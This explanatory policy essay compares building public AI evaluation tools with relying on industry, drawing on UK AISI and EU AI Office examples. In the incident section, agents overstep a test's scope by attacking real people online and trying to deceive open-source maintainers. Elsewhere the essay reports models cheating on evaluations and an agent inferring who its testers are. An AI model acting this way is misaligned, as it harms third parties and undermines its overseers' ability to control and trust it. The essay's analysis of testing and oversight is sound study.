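# Should AI safety regulators build their own evaluation tools or rely on industry?

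## What an evaluation tool consists of and who can build it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before they release a model. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to run them as well. The results bear on whether a company releases a model, what precautions it takes and, in some places, whether it has complied with the law.

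A government has to test a model to learn whether it could help someone break into a power company or make a pathogen, because the model's code doesn't show this. Testing requires tasks for the model, software to run them and people who can judge the results. The government can build all this itself, hire contractors, license private auditors, or accept what the AI companies supply. A company that tests its own product has a stake in the result, while a public body without that stake may lack the skill, computing power or access to find the model's dangerous capabilities.

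### One test, taken apart

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated company network that an attacker can try to break into without touching real systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

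The builders of a range first need a threat model, an account of who might use the AI to do harm and by what steps, to determine what is worth building. Zero Energy's threat model is an attacker who points a model at a corporate network and leaves it to work alone. AISI began with public "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on to custom networks because the puzzles were too simple, differed too much from real systems, and gave a poor picture of how defenders monitor an attack.

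The next component is the tasks. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack across four subnetworks and about twenty machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert some 20 hours. Zero Energy has stronger defences and, unlike its predecessor, no weak path planted for the model to find. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. SpecterOps's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, offers ranges to both government agencies and AI companies, so a firm that helps make the public test also sells to the companies that face it. Nothing suggests that this tie affected Zero Energy, but a regulator would want to know about it. Tasks can also come from outside government projects. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from a private evaluator's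 own test suites, one of which includes simulated network attacks.

The evaluation framework is the reusable software that presents the tasks to the model, then records and scores what it does. AISI publishes a framework called Inspect that other testers can use, so a company's tasks can run on a government's framework, or the reverse.

The model runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath of a cyber evaluation in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. With NCSC support, it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work around the end of September. A public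 body that builds its own tools gains independence but also takes on the risk of such accidents.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, added tools, more computing power or further training. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the institute allowed the Anthropic model 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at The Last Ones, and that performance was still rising at the limit. A tester with a smaller budget would have measured weaker performance. Elicitation can also require the developer's cooperation, whatever the tester's budget. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. For a model that runs on the company's own servers,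 only the company can provide such a version.

Grading turns the record of a run into a score. On a cyber range this is nearly mechanical, because AISI can count the steps a model completes. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Other subjects are harder to grade. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of AI institutes, distinguishes multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, where many answers may be correct and graders often need a rubric, meaning written criteria for awarding credit. For a question about pathogens, the rubric's writer decides how good an answer must be to count as dangerous.

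The last part is the threshold, the result at which somebody has to act. For Zero Energy, the threshold came from OpenAI's own safety policy, which has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level at launch, and AISI said its results supported the rating.

A government institute, a contractor, a security agency and the company under test each supplied part of a single evaluation. Choosing whether to build or rely on industry therefore involves several separate decisions. A regulator can, for example, build its own tasks but rely on the company for model access, without which those tasks measure very little. These decisions also recur. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it on first use. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

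### Developing a test, running it and judging the result

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of an audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, the first step is choosing or writing the set. The second is running the model through it, which can take a good deal of engineering even when the questions already exist. The third is reading the scores, deciding whether more tests or corrective measures are necessary, and writing the report. One organisation may do all three steps, or three organisations may do one each.

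In practice the steps overlap. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpreting a result accurately can require close knowledge of how the test was developed. On the Zero Energy range, for example, the model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but a setup error gave it a head start and no security team was watching the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Judging how far either fact should discount the result takes people who know the range in detail. Failures can also be hard to interpret without such knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range about industrial control systems, but the institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-network part. Someone told only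 that the model had failed would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Evaluators also need computing, data, funding and model access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls control over these infrastructure authority, and separates it from design authority, which is control over a test's design. It defines an evaluator as independent if it can use its own judgement on methods and findings, publish without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider, repeat its tests and keep going over time. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no published record of it running the models. The EU AI Office is the paper's example of the opposite position, running tests that others designed. Among twelve African evaluation projects, those with design authority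 but not infrastructure authority never had more than partial independence. This is a small sample, coded from public documents, but the mechanism is clear, because a tester who can lose access at the provider's discretion has a reason to be careful about what it finds.

### Conflict of interest, capture and in-house capacity

A tester has a conflict of interest when it gains or loses by the result of the test. Developers have this conflict when they test their own products, since a bad result can delay a release. An outside evaluator that depends on fees from developers has a milder conflict, because a developer that dislikes the findings can hire another evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluators typically work when frontier companies invite or pay them. Plans for licensed private verifiers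 would have to overcome this difficulty.

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to see its task as the regulated industry sees it. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, defines it as special interests shaping state action to serve private goals. Its forms include material capture, through inducements such as campaign donations or the prospect of an industry job, and cultural capture, in which officials come to regard the firms' people as colleagues or defer to their standing. For testing, the most important form is information capture, in which firms swamp the regulator with technical material or share only a chosen part of what they know. A public body may thus have no conflict of interest and still reach the industry's conclusions, because it has no other information to reason from.

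The usual remedy is in-house capacity, meaning the staff, software, computing and authority that let a public body test without outside help. Von Knebel argues that a regulator short of people and money relies on the firms it oversees, and that the ability to check their claims preserves its bargaining position. A regulator cannot be completely self-sufficient because industry holds the models, but in-house capacity can let it notice when an answer from industry is wrong.

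### Four routes to a test

For the development step alone, Thurnherr and colleagues set out four routes, with these strengths and weaknesses:

| Who develops the test | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A public institute | Information security; independence; access to classified information | Heavy use of public resources; little help to other test builders |
| A public institute with contractors | Specialised expertise; fairly easy oversight; access to classified information | Heavy use of resources; cost of coordination |
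| Third parties with grants | More builders; replication; room for experiment | Less quality control; less public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise; low cost | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

Zero Energy came through contractors. The memo's row for grants includes money from AI companies as well as public bodies. The difference matters greatly for conflict of interest, because a university group can publish an unwelcome result and keep its government grant, but may be less sure of keeping a grant from a developer.

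The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among the routes, though the abstract gives the number as nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the subject expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and how much is at stake, since a graver harm calls for a builder whose incentives favour preventing it. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider can verify that the finished test works. Policymakers are meant to apply the criteria in two steps, first asking which organisations could build the test at all, then which of those would be fastest and which are independent enough for a risk of that size. If the best candidate's interests conflict with the public's, policymakers must also ask whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work.

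The memo's appendix applies this to a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, in which testers attack the model with nearly full access to its workings. The expertise is rare, the information may be classified, the method requires deep access, and the potential harm to outsiders is very large. The first step rules out most candidates, because private firms find it hard to work with classified material at scale and in some areas cannot do so at all. The memo recommends that public bodies build the test in-house.

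A public benchmark of general knowledge lies at the other end. The widely used MMLU, for instance, has 57 tasks that range from mathematics to history and law. By the same criteria, such a test requires ordinary academic knowledge, no secrets and no more access than any paying user has. It is inexpensive and follows established methods, and anyone can inspect the questions and run them again. Almost every candidate passes the first step, so the choice can depend on speed and cost, and the developer's conflict of interest does less damage because others can catch a false score. However, public questions can also be collected as training data, and a model trained on them will score too well. Secrecy therefore has some value even in this easy case, though it makes a test harder for outsiders to verify.

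Most tests a safety regulator would want fall between these two, where the criteria give less guidance because the memo doesn't weight them. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that several grant-funded third parties build biological tests that use only unclassified information, perhaps with a legal duty on AI companies to build verifiable tests too. They recommend the same for cyber misuse tests when testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. The UK government, which had a security agency to draw on and developers willing to switch off safeguards, instead built its cyber ranges with a contractor. Either choice is defensible under the memo's criteria.

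### What other industries do, and whether it works

Stein and colleagues base their allocation of the work on existing practice. They compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU: aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. They scored the conditions of each industry and how much public bodies develop audits, collect evidence, judge it and check other auditors.

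Public involvement tended to be higher where there was more uncertainty about the risk, more potential harm to third parties, a higher cost of verifying a firm's claims, and more sensitive information, which the paper groups as "criticality". It also tended to be higher in concentrated markets, which makes sense because a public body can examine a handful of firms in depth but not thousands of radio devices. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity scored high, while radio devices and accounting scored low. The measures are rough. Uncertainty about a risk, for example, is based partly on the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft. An industry's overall score is a plain average of factors marked 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, which gives aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Based on this pattern, the paper recommends direct public involvement in safety-critical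 model tests, especially those that need deep access, and a private market under public oversight for benchmarks and for most audits of a company's governance and security.

The paper also estimates how many staff a public body would need for auditing. If AI remains as critical and concentrated as it looked in 2024, the answer for a jurisdiction the size of the United States is hundreds of people. The estimate takes the audit staff of existing regulators and scales it to the revenue of the US AI industry, which was then $25 billion. Scaling the 1,800 people in aviation gives 600 to 900, scaling the 1,200 in medical devices gives 100 to 200, and scaling the 40 in nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000. Because the method can turn 40 people into 2,000, its results are good to an order of magnitude at most. The paper calls the figures a first, simplistic estimate and concedes that the demand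 for audits may not track industry size.

A deeper limit, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes was effective. They assumed that a regime works when the character of the auditor fits the conditions of the industry, and they left the causal link between design and results to later research. The study therefore shows where governments have chosen to involve themselves, but not whether they chose well. In aviation, for example, Stein and colleagues find public bodies heavily involved in all three steps, while Von Knebel cites the same industry as an example of capture because Boeing was in effect regulating itself when serious faults in the 737 MAX went undetected. Judging which description is nearer the truth requires a record of what went wrong, whose tool missed it, and who eventually found the fault. AI testing has only a few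 years of such history, whereas aviation, banking, nuclear power and car manufacture have decades of it, including failures that investigators have examined in detail.

### Testing bodies and regulators

Contractors can't supply the authority that in-house capacity requires, and the main public AI testers differ sharply in how much authority they have. AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency. The two bodies work together, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their joint test of a Chinese model. Neither can order a company to change or withhold a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that supervises developers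 of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and its powers include fines.

That combination is rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU and the UK but not the United States or China. Eleven jurisdictions have some kind of evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings. The paper counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Thirty place the duty on a national authority, and 23 create institutes, toolkits or programmes without requiring any tests. Only six are in binding law. Two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 framework act, although the paper's abstract attributes such a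 duty only to the EU.

Self-assessment is the default. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for it and thirty allow an independent third party, with some overlap where an instrument offers a choice. Even the EU's binding duty to test the riskiest models does not require an outside tester. In the great majority of cases, the text names a kind of test but gives no benchmark, threshold or condition for failure, so a company that assesses itself decides what counts as a pass.

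## The UK AI Security Institute, which builds its own tools

Britain began building AI tests without a law requiring companies to submit their models for testing, and it still has no such law. In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its chair, who called the team one of the largest of its kind in the world.

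The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. A few months later it listed two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, so outsiders were involved in government testing from the start. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that its early recruits included leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and that it had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting top technical people to government on lower salaries than the private sector offers.

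AISI estimated that its first evaluation suites, which covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, took thousands of hours to build. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cites another £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no separate figure for the institute.

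AISI said after its first year that it concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best available in general ability. Its published tests cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers, and one exercise in July 2026 involved seven models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. NIST (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made security improvements after research that CAISI did with AISI.

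In December 2025 the institute published a trends report based on two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving but could still be bypassed in some way on every system tested. A developer can find this out about its own model but would struggle to do so for its competitors' models, because they have no reason to give it the same access.

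### How Inspect runs a test

Many of the institute's tests run on Inspect, its evaluation framework. The *Inspect* documentation explains the framework's parts with a small example, the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to see whether a person can tell what someone else believes.

An evaluation starts with a dataset, typically a table with one column for the input, which is the prompt for the model, and another for the target, which is either the correct answer or guidance on grading. In one example row, the model has to work out where Hannah will look for a sweater she moved from a bucket to the pantry, and the target is "pantry".

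A solver then gives the model the input. The simplest one sends the prompt and collects the reply, but testers can chain several together. In the example, one solver prompts the model to reason step by step, another collects its answer, and the last prompts it to criticise that answer. Much of the elicitation happens at this stage, since a solver can also run a long conversation with the model or wrap it in agent software that lets it plan and use tools. Testers who use the same questions but different solvers may get quite different scores.

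Next, a scorer grades the final output. If the answer is a single word, the software can compare text. If the model is likely to answer at length, as in the Sally-Anne example, a second language model can grade the answer. This makes big tests affordable, but the grader can make mistakes. The institute has published a statistical framework for checking how reliable such graders are.

Inspect can run model-written code in a sandbox. Testers can limit how long an attempt lasts and set rules for approving the model's actions. They can also give the same task to a person and compare that person's score with the model's.

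Finally, Inspect writes a log of each attempt, which testers can read sample by sample. The log matters because a tester who looked only at the scores could mistake a run in which the model cheated for one in which it showed real skill. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Perhaps Inspect's most useful feature for a public body is that the tester can run an evaluation on another company's model by changing the model's name in a one-line command. Inspect works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others, and with models that run on the tester's own machines. A government can therefore give every developer the same test instead of comparing scores from tests that each company designed for itself.

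### Who uses it

The institute released Inspect as open source in May 2024, so anyone can read, use and change the code. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, states that the aim is to share its testing capability with the wider community. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, wanted governments, researchers and companies to have a common technical base.

Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, already had its own evaluation framework when it tried Inspect. After a three-month trial, it dropped that framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It said Inspect had features it would have needed months to build, particularly secure sandboxes for agents and tools for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. METR, another evaluator, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. The institute says other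 government bodies have also adopted Inspect but doesn't name them. These testimonials come from the institute's own website, so we can learn little from them about anyone who tried Inspect and gave up. But Apollo switched even though it already had an alternative, which is better evidence of Inspect's usefulness than a download count.

Besides a framework, a testing body needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to track and pay for calls to the companies' models, and computing power. The institute says most teams build this from scratch and rarely document it. Its playbook describes the whole arrangement in five layers and links to the code where it is public. The top layer covers using supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download. A government that wanted its own institute could now start from these plans and save a good deal of the time and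 money that Britain spent.

The drawback of wide adoption is that the institute, Apollo and METR all rely on Inspect, so a fault in how it presents tasks or records results could mislead all three in the same way. If they reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Because the code is public, someone has a fair chance of spotting such a fault, but a regulator that wanted an independent check would still have to ask what software the second tester used.

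### An open framework and confidential tests

A developer who studies Inspect learns little about which questions the institute will ask, so the institute can publish the framework and keep the content of its sensitive tests confidential.

Publishing the framework lets others help develop it, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code. Outsiders can also check the method and rerun public tests. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations built on open benchmarks in areas such as coding and reasoning. These are useful for comparing models, but a model may have been trained on the questions.

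Keeping the content confidential avoids this problem and lets the institute use material it could not publish. AISI argues that a state body can bring national security information into its tests. A good test of biological danger might also teach a reader something harmful. But outsiders have to take the quality of a confidential test on trust. If a task contains a mistake, only people with access can catch it, and they may be the people who wrote it.

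It's also hard to keep a test secret from the model taking it. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is a problem for any tester, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

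### Where the institute depends on others

The institute relies partly on outsiders even for its software. Allaire has founded an organisation called Meridian Labs, and many of Inspect's contributors work outside the institute. This dependence is fairly harmless, since nobody can withdraw code that is already public, but if the outside contributors lost interest, the institute would have to find engineers to maintain Inspect.

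The institute also draws on private firms for expertise. SpecterOps helped to build the Zero Energy cyber range, and the evaluator Irregular worked with the institute on a study of how much computing a cyber test should allow. The study found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. This makes testing expensive for a public body, because the budget that was enough a year ago may not be enough now.

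The institute also does research with the companies whose models it tests. It expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025 under a new memorandum of understanding, and in May 2026 it announced work with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. It has also worked with Anthropic to study data poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training data. The institute hired from DeepMind when it started, and it pays less than the companies, so staff who leave could earn more by joining them. These research and staffing ties could lead to the capture that Von Knebel describes.

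There is little sign so far that these ties have softened what the institute publishes. In February 2026 it released an automated technique for defeating the best-defended models. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Neither result is favorable to its partners. But readers can't tell from published work which questions a tester decided not to ask, so this evidence is only partly reassuring.

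The institute's most important dependence on industry is for access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. It can download and test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with CAISI for Kimi K3. Comparing open models with closed ones also gives a rough idea of what the institute would miss if companies denied it access. In 2026 it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute limited to open models would have been studying in the autumn roughly the capabilities that closed models had in the spring, and it could not have warned anyone before the stronger models came out.

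### When Washington intervened

In 2026 the institute's access to models became subject to US government decisions. In June the US Department of Commerce ruled that Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two most advanced models. The company could not separate foreign and American users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes similar evidence that the school's researchers gave to MPs the day before.

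In September, the White House asked American developers to let US agencies test new models first, and not to share them with the British institute before release. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. The institute still published its findings on GPT-6 Astra three days later, so it had evidently not lost all access to American models. But it stood to lose access before release, when a test can still change what a company does.

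On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House. By December the institute was publishing results from OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

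The interruption lasted weeks and may have done little permanent damage. But it showed that the institute can lose access while keeping its capability, since the White House request took away none of its staff or software. In the terms of Adan and colleagues, the institute kept its authority over the design of its tests but had to wait for someone else to restore part of its authority over the infrastructure. This can happen even when the companies are willing to provide access. University of Surrey researchers conclude that Britain should negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, because a commercial contract offers little protection against an order from the supplier's own government.

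### The July 2026 incident

The institute's own testing had meanwhile caused problems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Testers ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations.

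The institute catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

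These figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's general rate of misbehaviour, because the institute traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, some runs influenced others, and the conditions were unusual.

The testers had chosen some of those conditions deliberately. They switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. Other conditions were mistakes. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had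 everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Monitoring was also weak. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a research system. No one had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

The institute already knew how to do better. It had fine-grained network controls on all its other evaluations, and in March it had published a benchmark of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. The agents in July neither broke out nor needed to, because the testers had left the internet open to them. The institute says it had accepted this risk with earlier generations of models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. A public body that builds its own tests has to keep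 revising its safety precautions as well as its questions, and the precautions are easier to neglect because test scores don't reflect them.

The institute handled disclosure fairly well. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and contacted others affected. It also released a technical report, 35 pages long according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which lists five factors that may have contributed to the incident. Staff reviewed about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour they might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who wondered whether this and similar incidents were stunts to show off the developers' models. That suspicion doesn't fit a public tester well, since most of the faults described in the report were the institute's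 own.

The institute then made three changes before it resumed its riskiest cyber tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, which used to be the default on the cyber ranges. New monitoring can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. Test designers now assume from the start that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they check that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI described these changes as the first phase.

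In a second study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model had behaved as it did. They recreated the evaluation as a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

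Anthropic did its own analysis, and the institute planned an independent review by METR. All three are connected to the matter, since Anthropic made the model, the institute ran the test, and METR relies on the institute's software. METR's connection is the weakest, and few organisations with no connection would have the skill to do the job. In other industries, a body that neither makes nor regulates the product often investigates accidents, but AI testing has no obvious equivalent yet.

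### The case for legal powers, and the missing bill

Two weeks before the incident, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, had published a critique of the arrangement. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's view that the AI Security Institute has world-class technical capacity but relies on voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. The group called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when harm comes to light.

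This criticism combines two complaints, and the events of 2026 bear on them differently. The first is that if the institute found a dangerous flaw and the developer chose to release the model anyway, the institute could publish its findings or warn ministers but could not stop the release. The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 show that voluntary cooperation can work when a fix takes little time or money and the company wants it. They don't show whether cooperation would work when a fix would delay a major product, which is when a regulator would need its powers.

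The other complaint is about access, and a British law might achieve less there than it appears to. It could overcome a company's reluctance, but it could not release an American company from an order by its own government, and in both June and September the obstacle came from the US government. A developer facing conflicting British and American orders might keep its model out of Britain. Compulsion could also reduce what developers now give the institute voluntarily. They hand over versions with the safeguards disabled, which goes well beyond ordinary access, and they might share less with a body whose findings could block a release. Putting the powers in a separate regulator would reduce this problem but probably not remove it, since the companies would know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator.

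The government has so far kept to the voluntary system. When the trends report came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the press that Britain was "building scientific capability inside government", Computer Weekly reported. After the July incident, he defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and offers to help the industry develop standards.

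According to the same document, the institute believes that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. If a model can do damage inside the company building it, testing shortly before release may be too late. Testers would need access earlier, when developers have even more reason to keep outsiders away.

By the end of November the government's language had become much more urgent. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham called for an international agreement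 that would, among other things, let independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government announced AI security plans in October 2026 that included changes to legislation. However, the bill that the Prime Minister's Office undertook on 30 November to pass is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The measures announced that day did not include a duty on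 AI developers to submit their models for testing.

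## The EU AI Office, which contracts for its tests

The EU is buying many of the tests that Britain chose to build, although it has legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects on public health, safety, security or fundamental rights could spread across the EU. In July 2025 the Office invited outside organisations to bid for about €9 million of work, most of it on tests for these models.

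### What the Office can demand from a developer

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's FAQ.

The Act sets out the Commission's main powers in four articles. Article 91, the mildest, lets it request the documents a developer must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Article 92 lets it test the model. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 provides for fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

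The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out when the Office may test a model. The Office can test for a developer's compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test for systemic risks without first requesting documents, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can then run the test itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run it.

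The European Commission settled the details in July 2026, less than two weeks before the powers took effect. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, access to the servers that host the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must also ensure that no technical constraint seriously hinders the test. Such constraints arguably include safeguards that would make the model refuse a tester's questions.

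The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions out of the developer's training data. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Like a British law, though, these powers could not override an order from the US government.

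Tests good enough for research may not be good enough for this kind of enforcement. Before the Commission fines a developer, it has to send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to its file. The developer can normally hire a few outside lawyers and technical experts to read the documents without redactions, though they must keep the contents secret. The Commission can withhold some material, including its internal documents, but if a test were the main evidence for a fine, the developer's experts would probably get to examine it in some form. The Office therefore needs people who can explain and defend a test, whoever built it.

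So far the Office has relied mainly on requests for information. It sent the first formal ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to the stronger powers in the AI Act when asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) quotes him as saying that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall a model in an extreme case.

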